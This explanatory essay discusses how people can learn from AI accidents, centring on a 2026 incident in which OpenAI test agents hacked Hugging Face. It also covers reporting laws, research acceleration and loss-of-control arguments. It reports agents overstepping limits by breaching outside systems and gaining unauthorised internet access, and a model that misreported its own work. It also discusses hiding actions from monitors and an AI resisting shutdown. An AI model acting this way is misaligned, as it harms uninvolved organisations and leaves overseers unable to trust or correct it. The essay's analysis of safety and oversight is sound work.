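The June alert, like the engineers' warning before the Challenger launch, seems to have been specific and practical to act on. Staff had traced the activity to agents moving through the company's network, and they could have stopped an internal test without inconveniencing any customer. They didn't yet understand what they were seeing, and a large company receives many alerts, so it's reasonable to make some allowance for hindsight. But OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

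On many of its training runs, OpenAI also used automated monitors to read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not use them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. Even so, the company had a remedy that it was using only in some places, like New York in 1889, when safer cables had been running under part of the city for seven years. Sam Altman later said that some accidents are unavoidable, which may be true of AI in general, but this incident is a poor example of an unavoidable one.

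### How long did OpenAI slow down?

OpenAI announced its slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's statement refers to a pause in training, though Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) described it as a pause in testing.

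The two-week slowdown was already over when the public heard about it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that training had resumed under tighter controls. OpenAI did not answer Reuters' question about when the slowdown had begun. If it was a response to the incident, it must have taken place between 20 July and 18 August.

On 25 September OpenAI said it had stopped training its latest models for a second time and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

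The two announced pauses add up to about 20 days:

14 days + 6 days (25 September to 1 October) = 20 days

The 20-day figure is a poor measure of the total delay. It leaves out the largest run, which was still waiting on 26 August and for which OpenAI gave no restart date, and the many smaller jobs that stopped immediately after the incident and restarted one by one as engineers moved them to more secure systems. But a 20-day pause need not delay a product by 20 days, since researchers can analyse results or prepare the next run while they wait.

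The new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pauses did, because monitoring is ongoing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of computers, a 100-day job monitored throughout would take 120 days. The real effect is smaller, because some parts of training don't need this monitoring and OpenAI can buy more computers.

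OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures. To measure the delay, someone would need OpenAI's early July schedule and the date it finished each run. They would also have to separate the effect of the incident from the effect of Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release.

### Which decisions did the incident cause?

OpenAI gave two reasons for the August slowdown, which it described as separate. They were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level, and much of the work on the model stopped until that work could move to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer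 slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

The Astra delay would probably have happened without the incident, since the policy already contained the threshold. The two-week pause is easier to attribute to the incident, because the company used it to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, where the incident had exposed weaknesses.

OpenAI's staff may also have influenced the decision to pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, as arguing that more researchers would have followed if OpenAI had not paused. Just over a week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had also threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, according to TechSpot. An accident can therefore slow a company indirectly,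 by strengthening people who already wanted it to slow down.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, Reuters later reported. OpenAI had contained the incident before the pause. This was a new accident, and it happened after a month of work on preventing this kind of access. Headlines had suggested a different cause because OpenAI announced the pause a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer.

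Three days after the second pause began, OpenAI scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that in tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

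OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its own test results, and the Hugging Face incident involved a different model, so the incident was not the direct cause. It may have been an indirect one, because in August OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, partly in response to the incident. The incident led to the shelving only if Astra would have passed under July's standards. Only people inside OpenAI could say whether it would have, and even they might not be sure.

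The shelving doesn't seem to have delayed customers much. They waited only weeks for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

### What Anthropic and Meta did

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure of the incident prompted it to investigate its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside organisation's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

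In mid-August Anthropic still appeared to be taking the opposite course from OpenAI. According to Axios, it said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some training. For several weeks it had stopped using the riskier sets of training tasks on unreleased models and suspended tests of their hacking ability. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, so the pause had probably begun before or around the time of the mid-August statement. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic had paused only part of its training, but the first alone would have given readers the wrong impression.

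Anthropic had also slowed some of its work before any of these incidents. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month because its staff were producing new ones faster than they could check them. They found problems with more than 10% of the tasks. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. This is evidence that companies can respond to ordinary signs of strain without waiting for an accident. But Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outsiders, where its July incidents happened.

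Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests, as Sabin reports, but Mark Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown, so similar accidents led companies to different conclusions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. To address this competitive pressure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to help build a way to slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

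### Did OpenAI deserve praise?

Some observers praised OpenAI for being open about the incident, but David Krueger, the founder of the advocacy group Evitable, said, "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk," according to Common Dreams. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

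Krueger has a good point about consent. OpenAI chose to test its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and Hugging Face, which had no say, suffered the intrusion. Being honest about a risk afterwards does not justify imposing it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the release of details so that others could study the attack. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August.

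OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of openness than its disclosure, because Hugging Face had already told the public about the intrusion and OpenAI would have found it difficult to stay silent for long. According to Reuters, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those organisations may not have known about it. If companies were only punished for such admissions, they would have a reason to stop looking. But the public can value disclosure and still hold a company responsible for the harm it discloses.

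Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the incident with words such as "rogue", because the models were doing a task people had given them, with faulty rewards. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, also blamed the people who designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and kept it running after the warnings.

OpenAI's findings support much of this. Its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways they shouldn't have. But the task did not require hacking anyone's servers, and some agents recognised this. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part. So people made the mistakes that allowed the incident, and the models also behaved in ways their developers did not want. The developers' mistakes are a good reason to demand better safeguards,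 but blaming the developers does not make the models easier to control.

The case that OpenAI learned something is fairly strong. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, saw the August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. To her, pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. OpenAI came close to this in September. Before it resumed training, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, whose developers then released corrected versions, so the pause helped protect people who had nothing to do with OpenAI.

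There are also reasons for doubt. The September accident showed that the August repairs were incomplete, although OpenAI contained it quickly enough to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

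Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted companies to slow down in a predictable way that outsiders could verify. The August pause met neither condition, because the public learned of it after it had ended and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to continue.

### When do accidents change policy?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters affect American policy in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn about the event at almost the same time.

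A focusing event draws attention to a problem, but Birkland does not think attention is enough. People who already wanted change must be organised and ready to use the event, and their opponents will try to play it down. He found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance policies for preventing damage, largely because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes. He also studied the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

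The Hugging Face incident fits Birkland's definition quite well. It was sudden and unusual, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot", meaning an accident small enough to survive that reveals a larger danger. The employees who signed the open letter were an organised group ready to use it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the incident, and other state officials asked the company to preserve documents.

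The federal government's response is harder to connect to the incident. President Trump's order asking companies to share models with the government before a wide release dates from June, so the incident cannot have caused it (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). The White House accord of 29 September came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. By then Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had reported incidents of their own, and Trump had just agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI's dangers. The Hugging Face incident was probably one of many reasons the companies came to the White House.

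The accord did not amount to a slowdown. Condon reports that a few days before it, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 3 December the White House said six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These deadlines put the accord into practice, so their connection to the events of July is even more distant than the accord's. Auditors might eventually give a company reasons to delay a model, but the commitments are voluntary.

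By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to the publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law, but less than five months had passed since the incident, too little time to conclude that it had failed to change the law. Congress took almost 17 months to act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, even though it had already been debating oil spill legislation for years.

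An AI accident can also be harder to see than an oil spill. Anyone could see the oil on Alaska's beaches, and a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan saw John Feeks die. The damage at Hugging Face was on servers that few people could inspect, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May that the public had not heard about. An accident of this kind can influence policy only if the victim notices it or the developer reports it.

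## Can people learn from AI accidents as they did from earlier ones?

People can learn from AI accidents, in some ways more easily than from plane crashes, but they may not have time to use what they learn. An accident makes a technology safer only under certain conditions:

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. Investigators can find its cause.
3. The finding reaches everyone who makes the technology.
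4. The next version resembles the last one closely enough for the finding to apply.
5. There is time to act before the next version arrives.

If any of these is missing, people learn little from the accident. Leaded petrol poisoned people for decades because nobody had measured the damage.

### How aviation learned from crashes

Sam Altman wants AI companies to copy aviation, which meets these conditions better than almost any other industry. American airlines must tell the National Transportation Safety Board about an accident immediately. They must also report some events that hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international aviation, the country where a plane crashes must investigate in order to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame.

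Investigators can only recommend changes. A regulator such as the FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly an affected aircraft until its owner has dealt with the fault. Regulators in other countries usually adopt the same directive, so a crash in one country leads to repairs in many others.

Flying has become much safer over the past half-century. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, and a co-author estimated a passenger's risk of dying each time they board a flight. MIT News gives their figures for the earliest period and the two latest ones, and a summary of press coverage from MIT News supplies the decades in between:

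| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years. The rate of fatal accidents has fallen similarly. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025.

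Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) finds that the rate of fatal jet accidents was 60% lower in the latest decade than in the one before. It leaves out the 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171, which killed 241 people on board, because an international study group had not yet categorized it. Including the crash would raise the latest decade's fatal accidents only from 31 to 32, but its deaths on board from 1,115 to 1,356.

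Investigations account for only part of the improvement in aviation safety. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* page attributes much of it to new technology in each generation of aircraft and to continuous small enhancements. The two explanations overlap, since engineers developed some of that technology in response to crashes, including the alarms that warn pilots they are about to fly into the ground.

Countries don't always follow aviation's rules, either. IATA found that they had completed only 63% of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023. Regions that completed more of their reports don't consistently have lower accident rates. African countries completed 19% and have the highest accident rate, but the countries of the former Soviet Union completed the most, 81%, and have the second-highest. North Asia completed 67% and has the lowest. One likely reason is that airlines everywhere fly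 the same few types of aircraft, so they benefit from other countries' investigations.

The Boeing 737 shows why it matters that each version resembles the last. The number of aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair per million departures fell from 1.76 for the original 737 to 0.88 for the second generation and 0.16 for the third, then rose to 0.27 for the fourth, the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software to the MAX that could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, and flying earlier 737s had not prepared pilots for it. A MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Although aviation has the best system of any industry for learning from accidents, regulators let the other MAXs keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia less than five months later.

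### Who has to report an AI accident?

In July 2026 the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's models, and few laws would have required OpenAI to report it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the American states that have passed laws on incident reporting for the most capable models. Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026. The other two start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025.

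California said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill by Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53 and considers the veto a mistake. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

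New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes what counts as an incident, including a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, or a theft of a model that leads to either. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An intrusion that injures nobody and does far less damage may well fall outside these definitions.

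This is a serious weakness because harmless failures let people learn without anyone getting hurt. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially, including near misses that no passenger noticed, to a system run by NASA. If pilots reported only crashes, investigators would have far fewer cases to study, and people would have died in each one.

The reports to New York will also be exempt from the state's public records law. Secrecy may make companies more candid, and publishing a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers. But other developers can't fix a problem they never hear about. NASA removes names and other identifying details from pilots' reports and publishes the rest, and a state could do something similar. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states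 share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would inform more governments, though not necessarily more developers.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) defend California's law as a way to gather evidence. They argue that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait, and that requiring companies to disclose what they know helps with both problems. But they also say California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, which is hard if the best-known AI accident of the year did not qualify as one.

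### Finding the cause and sending out the fix

Once someone has noticed an AI accident, investigators have some advantages over those who study plane crashes. A crash destroys the aircraft and often kills the crew. An AI developer can record every message a model writes and every command it runs. The developer can then restart an identical copy from just before things went wrong and change one circumstance at a time.

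Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 200. A thousand replays would produce about five examples to study, whereas an airline can't repeat a crash to find its cause. If engineers then change the model and see no failures in another thousand replays, the true failure rate has probably fallen below about 0.3%.

However, these replays are tests, and when models detect signs that they are being tested, their behaviour in use becomes harder to predict. A record of what a model did also doesn't fully explain why it did it. Investigators can measure the load that broke a bolt, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. OpenAI identified faulty training rewards as one reason its agents attacked Hugging Face, which is useful but less exact than an engineer's account of metal fatigue.

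AI developers can also distribute a fix much faster. Airlines may need months to replace a part in every aircraft, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all its customers within hours. This does not work for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies people already have.

The same uniformity makes a flaw more dangerous before anyone finds it. Suppose 1,000 AI systems each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail each day, and the chance that all of them fail together is practically zero. If they are copies of one model with a shared flaw that some event triggers on 1% of days, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 fail at once on about one day in a hundred. Engineers can learn from the steady small accidents that independent failures cause, whereas a shared flaw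 may cause no accidents for months and then a very large one. Aircraft of one type share design flaws too, but they fly in different weather with different crews, so they rarely all meet the same trigger on the same day.

Competition makes it harder for findings to reach every developer. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR's staff see a great deal of internal data but had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

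That was a reasonable concern, and perhaps even a safety concern, but it would apply to many accident reports. For example, explaining how a reward went wrong may reveal how a company trains its models. METR was also there because Anthropic had agreed to it, whereas a crash investigator doesn't need the manufacturer's consent.

### How quickly does the next version arrive?

METR's main finding concerns how much time people have to act. METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate is based on scores on an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

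METR acknowledges that its estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

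METR's tentative estimate is that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would mean for Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning starts from the fact that models improve for two reasons: developers use more computing power, and researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total while computing power grows as before, better methods have to contribute three units:

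1 + 1 = 2 units a year before

1 + 3 = 4 units a year now

Researchers would therefore have to improve methods about three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. They also need computing power for experiments, and she assumes that experiments and labour matter equally:

speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, researchers need four to nine times as much labour to find methods two to three times as quickly. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that they need ten times as much. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

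Her model is very simple, and she says the true figure could be much higher or lower. If her estimate is even roughly right, regulators, outside investigators and other companies' security teams will have trouble keeping up, because most of them still work at their old pace. Annex 13 allows about a year for a final accident report. At twice the earlier pace, models would improve as much in that year as they used to in two years.

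AI investigations can be faster than that. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after it linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. At the doubled pace, 37 days equals about ten weeks of earlier progress, which is much more manageable. But more work remained after the report, as another OpenAI model gained limited internet access in September through a different fault.

Outsiders also tend to learn about a model after its developer has moved on to a better one. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

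Experts were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even people with access to the data find it hard to agree on warning signs. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

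Some findings from an accident involving one model should apply to the next. Better monitoring and fewer open connections to the internet are useful whatever model is running. Findings about a particular model's habits are less likely to carry over, because its successor may have different ones, and a more capable model may find a way around a barrier that stopped the last. Developers would like to measure these differences between models in advance, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

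### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best argument that there is enough time. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish invention (developing new AI methods), innovation (turning those methods into products) and adoption (deciding to use the products). Each stage has its own speed limit. A laboratory can invent something in months, but hospitals, banks and factories need much longer to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

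Electricity fits this pattern. Factories took about 40 years after the first power stations to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around them. On this view, accidents would also arrive gradually, mostly in places where someone is responsible for dealing with them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

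Spending on AI has grown very quickly since they published the essay in April 2025. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, a fifteenfold increase in two years. In early 2026, revenue was growing at a rate of eight times a year.

The apparent acceleration comes partly from Anthropic, the faster-growing company, making up more of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If the two have equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold, the total grows 6.75-fold. Once Anthropic makes up three-quarters of the total, the total grows about 8.4-fold, even though neither company is growing faster than before.

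Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption. A company can buy a lot of AI without changing how it operates, and a few heavy users can account for much of the spending. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that most of the economy will need decades to adopt AI, though the revenue figures make that look less likely.

METR's finding is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject scenarios in which AI takes off quickly. AI companies can adopt AI in their own research without waiting for a hospital board or a regulator. If AI is already responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, adoption has been fast in the industry that determines how quickly everyone else's tools improve. A doubling on well-specified tasks is the kind of evidence someone would expect to see early in a fast takeoff, though it is not itself a takeoff.

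Slow adoption also does nothing to prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face incident.

### Could preventing small accidents make a later one worse?

All of this assumes that it is good to prevent an accident if people can, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident.

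They think safety work on AI may do the same thing. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest counting only an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of that first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

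It follows that people should not work on AI safety. The three philosophers offer this more as a puzzle than as advice, and want to know which premise is wrong. The argument does not apply to most safety measures. An aeroplane maintenance checklist, for example, does not obviously make later aeroplanes more dangerous. They concede that checklists may have led to larger planes and deadlier crashes, but think the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh that harm.

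Optimists reply that failure is not certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and the last few steps towards perfect safety are the hardest, whereas doing damage requires no precision. They argue that even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance between the two will fluctuate, and safety could fail the first time danger gets ahead.

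Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on certainty. Suppose the harm from a first failure doubles every year, and a safety measure delays that failure by two years. The failure will then be four times as bad:

2 × 2 = 4

If the failure is certain either way, the measure does harm. But if the measure also lowers the chance of any such failure from 100% to below 25%, it reduces the expected harm, because 0.25 × 4 = 1. That is a large reduction to ask of one measure, but still far from perfection. Cappelen and colleagues would answer that the required reduction keeps growing if AI keeps becoming more dangerous.

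Another reply is that safety work can limit the damage from a failure as well as prevent it. The climber might ask for handles fixed to the rock, which help her climb and also give her something to grab when she slips. The philosophers accept that this could be a good idea, but they worry that limiting damage becomes harder as AI becomes more powerful, and that some harm, such as death, cannot be undone.

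Another reply is that a serious first failure might teach people enough to prevent later ones, while a mild one might teach them very little. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb, so repeating the climb changes nothing. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough fall would make people give up climbing for good.

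This admission is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to defend early accidents, because a small accident helps only if the conditions for learning from it hold. A fall from four feet is better than a fall from forty only if the climber then stops or learns to climb safely. If she climbs again with the same grip, she breaks a few bones in the first fall and still dies in a later one.

The premise that safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails also depends on AI improving in the meantime. AI has kept improving so far, and safety work may even contribute to this by attracting money and customers, but developers choose whether to continue. If they hold their models at the same level for those two years, harm stops doubling, so the failure comes two years later and is no worse, and they have two more years to prevent it. The argument is much stronger against safety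 work that lets developers continue at full speed than against safety work combined with a slowdown. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow.

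## Could an AI accident be too large to learn from?

An accident is too large to learn from if it leaves nobody able to correct the mistake that caused it. No electrical or nuclear accident has come close to that, and neither have the AI accidents of 2026. People who fear loss of control think a future AI accident could be that large, because the system that failed might also stop people from repairing it.

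### Why trial and error needs survivors

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People usually deal with a danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, but with existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors".

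His argument has two premises:

1. Trial and error makes a technology safe only if someone survives the error with the power to correct it.
2. Some accidents would leave nobody in that position.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. The main exception is that people can sometimes learn about a fatal error without making it, from a smaller failure of the same kind, an experiment or a calculation. The second premise would be false for AI if no system could become powerful enough to stop people from correcting it, or if people always kept a way to shut such a system down.

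Electricity and nuclear power never put the second premise to the test, because the harm they can do has limits. A live wire kills whoever touches it, and the danger ends when someone cuts the current. A meltdown can contaminate a large area, but a reactor holds a fixed amount of fuel, and what escapes decays. Iodine-131, the main danger in milk after the Windscale fire, loses half its radioactivity every eight days. After 80 days, less than a thousandth is left:

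(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so parts of the land around Chernobyl are still unsafe. But the people who cleaned up the wreckage did not face active resistance from it, as they might from an AI system.

Loss of control has neither limit. An AI system is software, so it could copy itself to other computers, and the copies would not decay. If it was pursuing a goal, it would also have a reason to resist being shut down, since it couldn't achieve the goal while switched off.

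The death toll is a poor guide to whether people can learn from an accident. After John Feeks's death, New Yorkers could still bury their wires. An AI accident that killed 10,000 people would be terrible, but the survivors could still change the technology. If an accident killed nobody but left AI systems permanently in charge, people could no longer act on what they had learned from it.

### The first-attempt argument

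Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply this reasoning to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers can practise their safety methods only on systems too weak to take control. At some point they will build one that is strong enough, and the methods will have to work on it the first time. The argument needs four premises, and each could be false:

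| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Developers will build a system that could take control if it tried | Progress stalls, developers stop short of that level, or society's defences improve as fast as the systems do |
| Such a system might try | Training reliably gives systems the goals that developers intend |
| Success with weaker systems does not show that the methods will work on this one | The stronger system behaves much like its predecessors, or researchers learn to check its goals directly |
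| If the methods fail, people get no second attempt | The system's attempt fails, or people can still shut it down afterwards |

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and predict that, with anything like current methods, the first attempt will almost certainly fail. Someone can accept all four premises and still reject that prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair once it has left. Many probes have failed for reasons the tests missed, but many others have worked the first time.

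The third premise seems the most open to dispute. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on the last will probably work on the next, and developers never face a completely new kind of system. But a small gain in ability can greatly change what a system can do. A prisoner who can pick nine of the ten locks between his cell and the street is still in prison. Learning to pick the tenth takes only a little more skill, but the guards will have learned little from the first nine about what he will do outside.

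The phrase "first attempt" also understates the problem, because later attempts must succeed too. Suppose developers build 50 systems that could take control, and that each has an independent 99% chance of being safe. The chance that all of them are safe is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

so there is a 39% chance of at least one failure. The odds would be better if the early systems were safe and helped people to control the later ones.

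### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

The scientists who built the atomic bomb learned a great deal by trial and error, including from fatal accidents. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin died after separate experiments at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946. Each had been working by hand when he brought a plutonium core too close to a runaway reaction. After Slotin's death, the laboratory switched to running such experiments by remote control.

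In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a group of physicists in Berkeley that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that fusion released enough heat to make the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere, and nobody proposed testing this by exploding a bomb.

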